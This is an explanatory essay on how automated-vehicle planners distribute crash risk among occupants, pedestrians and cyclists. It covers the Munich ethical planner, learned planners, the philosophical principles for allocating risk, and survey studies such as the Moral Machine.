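Geisslinger introduces *γ* as an empirical factor that keeps *M* in a similar range to the other terms. In this example, raising *γ* from 4 to 5 moves most of the danger from the occupant to the pedestrian and the cyclist.

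Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports their objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The example shows such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces a choice, but the choice is only as defensible as the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose any weights and want a social consensus to settle them. As a start, the thesis describes an online survey that derives a person's weights for *B*, *E* and *M* from nine questions with two options each.

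### Results of the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. The researchers weighted all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. For comparison, they also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk.

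They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the other values were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for every group. The risk to the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to everyone outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was significantly lower with the ethical planner. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car, because a collision would hurt them more. The paper describes these differences in words and charts, without percentages.

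The planner calculated these risk scores with the same model it used to minimise them, so some improvement was to be expected. The harm in the simulated crashes is a somewhat more independent test. Geisslinger and colleagues say it largely confirms the result, except that the ethical planner did about as much harm as the selfish one to all road users outside the car taken together. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulations therefore show that a planner can move estimated risk away from pedestrians and cyclists while adding little risk for the occupants, but they are much weaker evidence that it would injure fewer people.

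When Tolksdorf and colleagues used Wale-Net in their own simulations, it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments, which matter most in an emergency. Overconfidence makes the predicted area of likely positions too small, so a path just outside it appears almost free of risk. They replaced the worst predictions with a simple model in which a road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn.

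### Risk from the other driver's position

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own sensor data and predictions. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because two road users in the same encounter can face different risks. A collision may injure one far more than the other, and one may be much less able to predict what the other will do. In their example, an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. Its planner may calculate little risk because the car has tracked the slower vehicle throughout, but the people in that vehicle are frightened.

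The Munich planner takes unequal severity into account, since its formula for the change in speed treats a heavy and a light road user very differently. The claim that it ignores this is therefore wrong, but the planner does ignore what other road users can foresee.

Their own planner can minimise risk in three ways. The egoistic setting uses the expected severity of a collision for the car, given its uncertainty about the others. The altruistic setting uses the expected severity for the others, given their uncertainty about the car. The collective setting uses the average of the two:

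collective risk cost = (egoistic risk cost + altruistic risk cost) / 2

Almost no models exist of how well other people can predict an automated car, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 recorded on US Highway 101. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two.

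The settings changed how the car drove. When it had to turn left across traffic, it turned before another vehicle arrived under the egoistic setting, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two. When merging under the collective setting, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the other vehicles could predict it well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back if they could not.

The collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7.45 to 8.71% compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered each other road user's by 8.4 to 22.28%. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly, but the combined risk cost was equal or lower under the collective setting. The average distance the car covered differed by less than 2% in all three types of scenario. Pure altruism did worst overall because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently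 lowering the others' risk much further.

Tolksdorf and colleagues asked whether minimising risk from the car's viewpoint can raise it for other people. It does when compared with a planner that considers both sides. The Munich simulations suggest that it doesn't when compared with a planner that ignores risk altogether, because even a selfish planner, which counts only the car's own risk, lowered the risk for every group, including pedestrians and cyclists.

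It is less clear that the collective setting would prevent injuries. As in Munich, the simulated drivers did not react to the car, so their uncertainty about it could not cause a crash by making them brake too late or swerve. The study partly measured how dangerous the car would seem to a driver with limited information, which is not the same as the probability of being hit. That perceived danger has some moral importance of its own, and on a real road a surprised driver may well make a mistake.

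### Trade-offs in lane position and following distance

Software can shift risk from one person to another even if nobody has written a formula for doing so. Suppose an automated car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving left increases the risk to the car's occupants, who would come off worse in a collision with the truck, so no position is neutral. Many planners penalise leaving the centre of the lane. That penalty may be there only to keep the driving tidy, but it also determines how closely the car passes the cyclist.

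In a 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues noted that a 2014 Google patent described how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. They worried that manufacturers would have a commercial reason to protect their customers in this way at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists. They compared this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which the European Union prohibited and which increase the danger to pedestrians. Such positioning would be harder for inspectors to spot than a bull bar, because they could detect an extra 20 centimetres of distance from trucks only by measuring it.

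Following distance works in much the same way. The Munich formula for the change in speed can show who would suffer if a 1,500 kg car ran into the vehicle ahead while closing on it at 36 km/h:

| Vehicle ahead | Its change in speed | The car's change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle and rider, 250 kg | 31 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Truck, 15,000 kg | 3 km/h | 33 km/h |

A planner that minimised only the risk to the car's occupants would have good reason to keep well back from a truck, but much less reason to keep back from a motorcycle. A planner that kept the same distance from both would give the motorcyclist more protection, even if its engineers thought of the rule only as a way to keep traffic moving.

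### Planners that learn from driving data

A learned planner gets its driving behaviour from examples or from trial and error. In imitation learning, engineers show a neural network what human drivers did in many situations and adjust its internal values until its paths resemble the drivers' paths. In reinforcement learning, the network tries manoeuvres, usually in simulation, and the engineers' program rewards good results and penalises bad ones.

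Software that learns by imitating human drivers can acquire a trade-off rule that nobody chose. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 occasions on which a driver passed a cyclist, 800 with a gap of 1 metre and 200 with a gap of 1.5 metres. If the network can't tell these situations apart and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its gap and the drivers', it will learn to leave the average, 1.1 metres. No engineer wrote that figure into the code or asked whether it was fair to cyclists. Data from a city with more considerate drivers would produce a wider gap, and so would deleting the closest passes before training. The person who cleans the data may therefore have more influence on a cyclist's safety than the person who designs the network.

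Geisslinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, quoting Etzioni and Etzioni's remark that watching people teaches a vehicle what is common, not what is ethical. They added that learned models can make unwanted decisions in situations that are rare in the training data. Unavoidable accidents are rare in that data, which may contain thousands of ordinary passes for every emergency swerve, so the network's response to a pedestrian who steps out beside a cyclist is largely extrapolated from normal driving.

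With reinforcement learning, engineers write down some of the trade-offs. If the training program deducts 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for every second of delay, a collision counts the same as about 17 minutes of delay. But the finished network drives in ways that scored well in training, without referring to these numbers, and its behavior may not carry over to a street unlike any in the simulation.

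A planner can also combine explicit and learned rules. The Munich software has a written cost function, but its collision probabilities come from a neural network, Wale-Net. Since the probability is multiplied by the weight, an error in the probability has the same effect as a change in the weight. If Wale-Net consistently underestimated the chance of hitting a cyclist by 10%, cyclists would in effect have a weight of 0.9 in the term for average risk, even though the code gives everyone a weight of 1. A reviewer who checked only the weights would conclude that the planner treats everyone equally.

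### What a reviewer can inspect

| | Explicit trade-off rule | Learned trade-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | the weights, the harm curve and the cap, and the effect of changing each of them | the choice of training data, the rewards and penalties in training, and behaviour in test scenes |
| After a crash | the risk and cost of each candidate path, if the vehicle saved them | the sensor data and the path the car took, and reruns with one detail changed |

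Anyone with a suitable computer can do the checks on the Munich planner before release. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public code repository, includes settings named "ethical", "ego" and "standard", along with instructions for running all 2,000 scenarios. A full evaluation takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. A reviewer could double the weight on equality, run everything again and see who gains and who loses. Some mistakes can be found without a computer, such as the flaw in the responsibility term, which anyone can see by working through the algebra. The simulations could not have exposed that flaw because they left responsibility out.

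One reason the 2021 paper gives for preferring explicit risk calculations is that investigators could inspect them after a crash and establish why the vehicle acted as it did. This requires the vehicle to have saved them. The repository recommends at least 200 GB of storage for the logs of the 2,000 scenarios, or about 100 MB each, so a manufacturer would have to decide how much to keep and for how long.

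The same paper described it as a pressing problem that nobody could explain how a learned planner had arrived at a particular action. That judgment is five years old in a fast-moving field, but a network still need not contain any single number for the weight it gives a cyclist's risk. Reviewers can instead test its behaviour by replaying a scene with the cyclist half a metre further to the right, or with a car in the cyclist's place, and measuring how the planned path changes. Enough of these tests would show whether the planner consistently leaves less room for some road users than for others, at least in the situations tested.

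Working out why a learned planner chose a path is harder. In the first example with the parked van, the pedestrian's risk from braking in lane was 0.21 and the cyclist's risk from steering left was 0.20. If a learned planner brakes in lane, it may in effect be giving the cyclist's risk more than 1.05 times the weight of the pedestrian's, or it may be weighting both equally and putting the chance of hitting the cyclist at 53% instead of 50%. The path is the same in both cases. An explicit planner logs the probability and the weight separately, so a reviewer can tell whether to correct a prediction or question a value judgment.

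## Which principle should decide who bears the risk

A reviewer cannot judge whether a planner gives each person's risk the right weight without a principle for deciding who should bear the risk. Philosophers disagree about which principle to use. Two cases with invented figures help show where the principles differ.

In the first, a truck drops its load in front of an automated car that has no room to stop. The car can steer left, towards a cyclist wearing a helmet, or right, towards a cyclist without one. Either way it has a 50% chance of hitting the rider. A collision would cause an injury of severity 0.4 to the rider with the helmet and 0.6 to the rider without, so their risks are 0.20 and 0.30.

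In the second case, a child runs out from between two parked cars. If the automated car brakes in its lane, the child's risk is 0.30. If it also steers towards the kerb, it misses the child but exposes an adult waiting on the pavement to a risk of 0.25.

### Minimising total expected harm

The simplest principle is to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk. This gives everyone's injuries the same weight. It also lowers nearly everyone's own chance of injury, because hardly anyone knows in advance whether they will be in the lane or on the pavement. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that minimising harm therefore tends to spread risk equally, if we measure the risk before anyone knows which emergencies they will meet. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who only ever travels a certain road in one direction.

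The cyclist with the helmet is a more troubling exception. She wears it on every trip, so this comparison always counts against her. The car steers towards her because the precaution she took would make her injuries less severe.

Cyclists would probably keep wearing helmets even if helmets attracted cars. Suppose a helmet causes one extra crash for every 1,000 that would have happened anyway. With the severities above, it prevents 0.2 units of harm in each of the 1,000 crashes, or 200 in all, and adds 0.4 in the extra one.

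The unfairness is harder to dismiss. A defender of the principle can rightly point out that the rider with the helmet is far better off wearing it over all her trips, and that steering towards the other rider would cause 50% more harm. These points give her a good reason to keep wearing the helmet, but they don't explain why the rider who left his at home should benefit from hers.

The Munich planner would score the two riders alike, because its harm formula has no term for a helmet. A more accurate injury model would introduce the problem. Engineers could leave helmets out on purpose, but if the car then went left and right equally often, the average harm in such cases would rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

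In the second case, minimising the total sends the car towards the adult on the pavement, who had no part in creating the danger.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen objects to adding up small harms. He imagines a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars and hurt nobody. With enough cars, the combined damage would outweigh the cyclist's injury. Kauppinen therefore counts a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the harms competing with it. Software could sort harms into five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. It would minimise the chance of death first and consider the next class only when that chance was negligible. This protects the cyclist's arm, but it doesn't help the rider with the helmet, since both riders in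 that case face serious injury.

### Giving priority to the worst-off person

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they didn't know what position they would hold in society. Rawls thought that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would make the worst position as good as possible, which is the maximin rule. Leben applies it to crashes. The software estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and if all the chances tie, it chooses at random. The rule is appealing because smaller gains for many people cannot outweigh one person's desperate position.

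Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1% chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 99% chance. The algorithm picks the option where the worst-off person has the better chance of survival, so the car brakes. On average, about 3.8 people die if it brakes and 1.0 if it swerves. If the pedestrians each had a 1% chance and the passenger 5%, the car would swerve.

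According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben answers that people might well prefer maximin if they truly had no idea who they would be, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently. His opponents could give the second answer too. The first faces a challenge from the economist John Harsanyi, whose rule Leben rejects. Under that rule, the person behind the veil assumes an equal chance of being anyone involved. In this example, that person has a 76% chance of dying if the car brakes and a 21% chance if it swerves. Leben thinks this reasoning unfairly discounts what happens to each individual, but it is hard to see why someone who might be any of the five would choose braking.

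Keeling makes a related criticism in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His argument uses a standard axiom of rational choice. If you prefer A to B and B to C, there must be some chance of C so small that you would accept it to get A instead of B. For example, A could be visiting a friend across town, B staying at home and C dying on the way. Most people will accept a tiny chance of C to get A, but someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would stay at home however small that chance was.

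Keeling also questions whether Rawls's theory covers these cases. The theory deals with primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a 5% chance of survival is only a chance of getting one. If the software knew for certain who would live and die, Leben's tie-breaking steps would save the larger group, because the lowest chance of survival would be zero under either option and the next-lowest would then decide. The four pedestrians in the example therefore lose out because of a gap between 1% and 5%, which a car could hardly estimate reliably in an emergency.

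Under maximin, the car still steers towards the careful cyclist, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 0.20, compared with 0.30 if it steers towards the other rider. In the second case, it still steers towards the adult on the pavement. Whenever each manoeuvre endangers only one person, protecting the worst-off and minimising the total risk lead to the same choice.

### Shifting risk to whoever created the danger

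Kauppinen makes a better case for protecting the adult on the pavement. In his main example, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and she can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards him, even though steering would endanger one person instead of three, because the students took a risk and it would be unfair to make a bystander bear the consequences.

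He says that the students are "liable" to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it in this situation. They don't deserve it, and they may not even be very blameworthy. On his account, a person is liable if it is possible to shift the risk to them and they meet three conditions:

- they were in a position to know that their action carried a real risk of creating such a situation;
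- they could have done something else without unreasonable cost;
- they acted voluntarily.

Marathon runners who follow a misleading sign into traffic, believing the road is closed, do not meet the first condition. In that case, Kauppinen would let the driver steer towards the one pedestrian to avoid hitting three runners.

Kauppinen himself raises the obvious practical objection. The truck and the runners look much the same from the road in both stories. To tell reckless students from lost runners, software would have to judge what they knew, and he thought this quite impossible for vehicles of the time and the near future. Automated cars still sometimes misread traffic lights when he wrote this. Their perception has improved since, but even a perfect camera facing the road would not show that somebody had put up the wrong sign around the corner.

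The child who runs out shows that responsibility can be hard to judge even when the car perceives the scene correctly. An adult who dashes into the road without looking meets all three conditions. A four-year-old presumably doesn't meet the first, and a nine-year-old may know the rule about looking both ways but be unable to follow it when excited. Suppose the software reduces the weight of each person's risk by their share of responsibility, as the Munich planner can, and the adult on the pavement has none. The car then brakes in its lane if the child's share is more than one-sixth (0.30 × 5/6 = 0.25), and otherwise steers towards the adult. Somebody would have to decide whether a nine-year-old is more than one-sixth responsible, and some countries' anti-discrimination rules might prevent the software from using age to determine that share.

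Assigning risk by responsibility doesn't protect the cyclist with the helmet either. Riding without a helmet makes an injury worse but doesn't create the emergency, so the other rider isn't liable on Kauppinen's definition, and the car goes back to minimising serious harm. Kauppinen could extend his account so that people also bear the extra harm that results from skipping an easy precaution. The software would then treat both riders as if they wore helmets, so their risks would count as equal and it would have no reason to hit one rather than the other.

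Kauppinen also applies the principle to the car's user. Jerry maintains his automated car carefully, but it goes out of control through no fault of his. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Kauppinen argues that Jerry is slightly liable because he chose a form of transport that he knew might endanger others, so the programmer should by default direct more of the risk to him. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin disagree. They say a user whose car crashes did nothing different from any other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen accepts that this clears Jerry of blame, but not that Janey should therefore bear the harm. He seems right about Janey, though his argument makes nearly everyone who travels by motor vehicle slightly liable, including people who have few alternatives.

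If software can't judge liability, Kauppinen would consider either accepting some injustice to reduce injuries overall or requiring human drivers to take control where they might collide with people. He expects the second option to cause more accidents but save some innocent people. That option depends on drivers judging recklessness well in the time they have. His evidence is that we resent a subway passenger who pushes us through inattention but not one who loses balance. However, nobody has to make that judgment within a second.

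### Fairness between automated and ordinary cars

Manufacturers may want to favour their own customers, but none of these principles protects people just for being customers. Leben quotes Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, who said in 2016 that if a car could save only one person for certain, it should "save the one in the car". He added that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

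Berkey shows what this priority could mean for people in ordinary cars. In one of his cases, an automated SUV comes upon a small car carrying two people, which has swerved round an animal and stopped across the SUV's lane. A truck is approaching in the other lane. If the SUV crosses in front of the truck to the far shoulder, the truck will probably swerve and hit the small car. The expected deaths below are calculated from Berkey's percentages.

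| The SUV's manoeuvre | Danger to its occupant | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the small car | probably a minor injury | about 1 |
| Swerve into a concrete wall | 30% chance of serious injury, 2% chance of death | 0.02 |
| Cross to the far shoulder | 10% chance of a minor injury | about 1.3 |

An SUV programmed to prioritize its occupant crosses to the shoulder. It might not touch another vehicle, so a crash report could omit the SUV.

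Berkey expects automated cars to be expensive at first. If they all favoured their occupants, wealthier people would become safer partly by moving danger onto people who couldn't afford to switch. He therefore wants firms to distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, so his principle mostly rules out favouring occupants and otherwise agrees with harm minimisation, even in the case of the helmet. But he suggests that people in vehicles should bear more of the risk than people on foot, who endanger hardly anyone. If the car in the second case could hit a parked car instead of the child or the adult, his suggestion would give it a reason to do so.

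Berkey thinks that while access to safer cars depends on wealth, nobody should lose protection for being unable to pay. If everyone could afford to switch, he would agree that people who did so had earned a larger share of the safety these cars bring, because those who kept driving would be choosing to endanger others. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving an ordinary car could under certain conditions become as wrong as driving drunk. Berkey accepts that cheap shared rides would weaken his concern about access. This matters now that some of the safer cars are robotaxis, which passengers don't have to buy.

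Firms already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants and endanger everyone else, and few people call this wrong. Berkey replies that perhaps more people should. A harder objection is that automated cars could make everyone safer even if they favoured their occupants, and that customers may refuse to buy impartial ones. Berkey concedes that biased cars would be better than none if those were the only options. He doubts that they are, because firms could explain to customers how safe an impartial car would still be, though whether enough customers would then buy one is an empirical question.

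He concludes that each firm has only a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, since holding back would no longer change much. He would prefer a legal requirement, and his argument supports this, because a duty that lapses at the first violation gives the public little protection.

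### Choosing at random

If two people have equally strong claims to safety, a lottery gives each of them the same chance. A human driver can't credibly toss a coin in an emergency, but software can, and it can record the draw. In the case of the two cyclists, choosing left or right at random would avoid counting the helmet against its wearer. The average harm would be 0.25 instead of 0.20, the same as with a planner that can't see helmets.

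The drawback of a lottery is easier to see when the groups differ in size. If a car must kill either one pedestrian or two, choosing by a fair coin toss leads to 1.5 deaths on average instead of one. Supporters of the lottery reply that deliberately choosing the one treats that person's life as something to trade for the other two, whereas a lottery selects nobody in advance.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested how many people accept leaving such a choice to a random draw. In a German laboratory, students earned money through a tedious task. Some then had to choose between wiping out one person's earnings, wiping out two other people's earnings, or letting a computer pick between these options with equal odds. Of the 50 who decided about real money, 48% took it from the one person and 46% chose the draw. Among 52 who decided hypothetically,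 the figures were 56% and 35%. The groups are too small to show that real stakes made the difference. Another 72 students rated the morality of the choices, and half rated the draw highest, so many of those who chose it were probably not just avoiding a decision.

The researchers then asked 389 Americans about an empty automated car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. About 68% wanted it to kill the one, and 31% wanted it to choose at random. When 372 others considered two hospital patients, one younger and the other more likely to survive, 51% preferred a random choice. Support for a lottery seems highest when people can't easily say which outcome is less bad. The study offered only lotteries with equal odds, so it doesn't show what people would think of a weighted one.

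Kauppinen suggests a weighted lottery for Jerry and Janey, with perhaps a 4/5 chance that the car risks Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance that it risks hers. This would reflect his slight liability without putting the whole risk on him. A lottery could also work for the child and the adult, but engineers would have to set the odds, and they would again face the question about the child's responsibility.

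The car would also have to draw lots only once and keep to the result. If its planner chose a new path ten times a second by tossing a fair coin, the chance of it changing direction at least once within a second would be 511 in 512, and the car might hit both cyclists.

### Letting the owner choose

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar complained that the debate had largely ignored who should decide, and he illustrated this with the tunnel problem. You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of a tunnel entrance. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar would let buyers choose their car's ethical settings, based on a comparison with medicine. Doctors don't make end-of-life decisions without consulting the patient,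 and engineers arguably have even less authority to make them for a passenger.

The comparison with a patient who refuses treatment works for a passenger who would rather die than kill a child, but not for one who wants the car to hit the child, because the patient decides only about their own life. Other writers have called a control that lets users make this choice an "ethical knob". Kauppinen would let users set it to sacrifice themselves, but not to save themselves by sacrificing an innocent person.

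A defender could answer that morality doesn't normally require people to die for strangers. Kauppinen replies that a driver at the tunnel faces almost certain death, while a person choosing a setting at home accepts only a minute chance of ever needing it. He thinks morality can demand this far smaller sacrifice. He also thinks that if the child is too young to be liable, the car should by default direct most or all of the risk to the passenger.

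Millar is right that engineers have no special authority over such choices, but neither does the owner when someone else's life is at stake. In the case of the two cyclists, the owner isn't in danger, so the comparison with a patient doesn't apply. The owner of a robotaxi would be a company with a commercial interest in the choice.

### Disagreements that data could narrow

Each of these positions relies partly on facts that researchers could establish.

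| Principle | What better data could show | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | how much helmets reduce injuries in such crashes | whether a precaution may count against the person who took it |
| Protect the worst-off | each person's chance of survival | whether a small gap in those chances should outweigh numbers |
| Shift risk to those responsible | how well children of different ages judge traffic | how much understanding makes a child liable |
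| Share risk fairly in mixed traffic | who uses automated cars, and whether people will buy impartial ones | whether people may buy safety at others' expense |
| Choose at random | how many extra injuries a lottery causes | whether equal chances are worth those injuries |
| Let the owner choose | which settings owners would pick | whether owners have any right to decide for others |

Better data could make the dispute unimportant by showing that helmets make almost no difference when a car hits a cyclist. The two risks would then be nearly equal, and it would matter little which way the car steered. But if helmets made a large difference, more accurate data would give a harm-minimising planner a stronger reason to aim for the careful rider who wears one, and people who find this unfair would object more strongly.

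A few rules need less information. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should never swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving puts others at risk. Under this rule, the car would brake in its lane and hit the child, without estimating anyone's responsibility or comparing 0.30 with 0.25. But no measurement could show that this rule is better than the others.

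### Checking the software when people dispute the standard

Suppose the car has steered towards the cyclist with the helmet, and a reviewer has the complete log. She can check whether the camera identified the helmet correctly, whether the severity figures match hospital records, and whether the program chose the lower of the two risks. If she finds no mistake, the software did what a harm-minimising policy requires, which is also what critics of that policy object to. She cannot settle that disagreement from the log.

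A live supervisor would have the same problem even with unlimited time. If he steered the car towards the other rider, he would replace the designers' answer with his own, and a second supervisor who believed in minimising harm might reverse his decision.

Leben would reject this description. He believes that morality developed to solve the practical problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate, and that some solutions are objectively better than others. Choosing a trade-off rule would then be an engineering task, like building a bridge, and a reviewer could in principle check the answer. But engineers agree on what a bridge is for, and everyone can see when one fails. Kauppinen and Berkey also appeal to fair terms between people who share the road, and they reach different conclusions from Leben's. We couldn't tell from a crash which of them is mistaken, because they would agree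 about what injuries occurred but not about whether those injuries were acceptable.

Reviewers can still catch errors where the principles agree. When Berkey's SUV meets the stopped car, steering into the wall gives the lowest expected number of deaths, leaves the worst-off person with the best chance of survival and avoids favouring the wealthy. A reviewer who found that the software had steered across the truck's path could call that a fault without choosing between Berkey, Leben and the harm minimisers. The principles disagree about the two cyclists, so there she can only compare the car's behaviour with the principle its maker adopted, and only if the maker stated it.

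## What people choose in life-and-death dilemmas, and what such experiments show

A regulator who can't settle which principle is right might ask the public. Researchers usually study public opinion with sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which some people survive only if others come to harm. In a typical experiment, the participant sees two outcomes, both certain, and must choose one. It is hard to infer someone's reasons from a single choice. A participant who saves a girl crossing on green rather than an old man crossing on red may be choosing by age, sex or who obeyed the traffic light.

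Conjoint analysis separates these reasons by varying all the features at random over many cases. If chance decides whether the younger person is also the one crossing legally, the other features even out, and any remaining difference between young and old must come from age. Researchers report that difference as the average marginal component effect (AMCE):

AMCE for age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

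An AMCE of 0 means age made no difference, and 1 means respondents always saved the younger side. When a young group faces an old one, the probabilities of saving each group add up to 1, so an AMCE of 0.49 means respondents saved the young about 75% of the time.

The AMCE doesn't measure how many people hold a view. A value of 0.49 could come from a public in which 49% always save the young and the other 51% ignore age.

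### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans simpler questions in six online surveys. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second (451 people), only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

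The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding in the car with somebody else. Even those who pictured a family member beside them rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. But the median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, against 50 for a car that would protect them even if ten or twenty pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different kinds of software. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

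A law is the usual remedy when everyone wants others to behave well but would rather be exempt. However, among the 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint, even when software could save ten lives. The 393 people in the last survey gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying a regulated one.

Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that such a law could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated cars would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and the rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent another 10. If the rule delayed adoption by a year, it would take 500 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had allowed.

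That argument relies on what people said about a purchase none of them could yet make. The questions also presented the fatal case directly, whereas a real buyer, as Kauppinen points out, accepts only a minute chance of it. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that their results reflect opinion at the very beginning of a public issue and may not last. But they expect rare dilemmas to attract heavy publicity, so a buyer might well have one in mind. A robotaxi passenger decides whether to get in, a choice the surveys didn't cover.

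### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers and several colleagues then put conjoint analysis online as a game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, an automated car either stays on course or swerves, and one of two groups dies. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. In those 12, chance also determines which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

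Respondents most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Respondents most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Their preferences for staying on course and for saving pedestrians over passengers were weak.

Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. Age, education, sex, income, politics and religion each shifted the preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women preferred to save women, though women did so more strongly.

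Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues described each of 130 countries by its nine AMCEs and had a program repeatedly merge the most similar ones, which left three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with a French past.

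The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries gave more weight to status.

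The project's public website shows rescaled scores, which are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists them for four countries:

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| High status over low | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

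Each score is (the country's AMCE − the lowest AMCE) / (the highest − the lowest), over 117 countries. Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for saving more lives was the weakest of the 117, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to how many people were saved.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Moral Machine users judged accidents from the outside. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned each of their German participants the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants had 15 seconds to choose whether the car would hit an obstacle and kill whoever was inside, or hit whoever was on the road.

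Two experiments presented dilemmas between saving one passenger and saving one, two, five or ten pedestrians. One had 325 participants, recruited mainly around a university, and the other had 365 from an online panel. Two more experiments, with 312 and 388 participants, presented dilemmas between saving one pedestrian and saving up to ten passengers. In all four, participants in the role of a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger or passengers, and those in the role of a passenger were the least willing.

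The gap still narrowed when there were more people on one side. Most "passengers" would give up their own life to save two or more pedestrians, and most "pedestrians" would give up theirs to save several passengers. With one life on each side, most people sacrificed the passenger, except for the "passengers" in one of the online samples. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 848 people, reported in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, only about a quarter sacrificed the pedestrian when there was one person on each side. The proportion hardly changed when the researchers switched which of the two would die if the car stayed on course.

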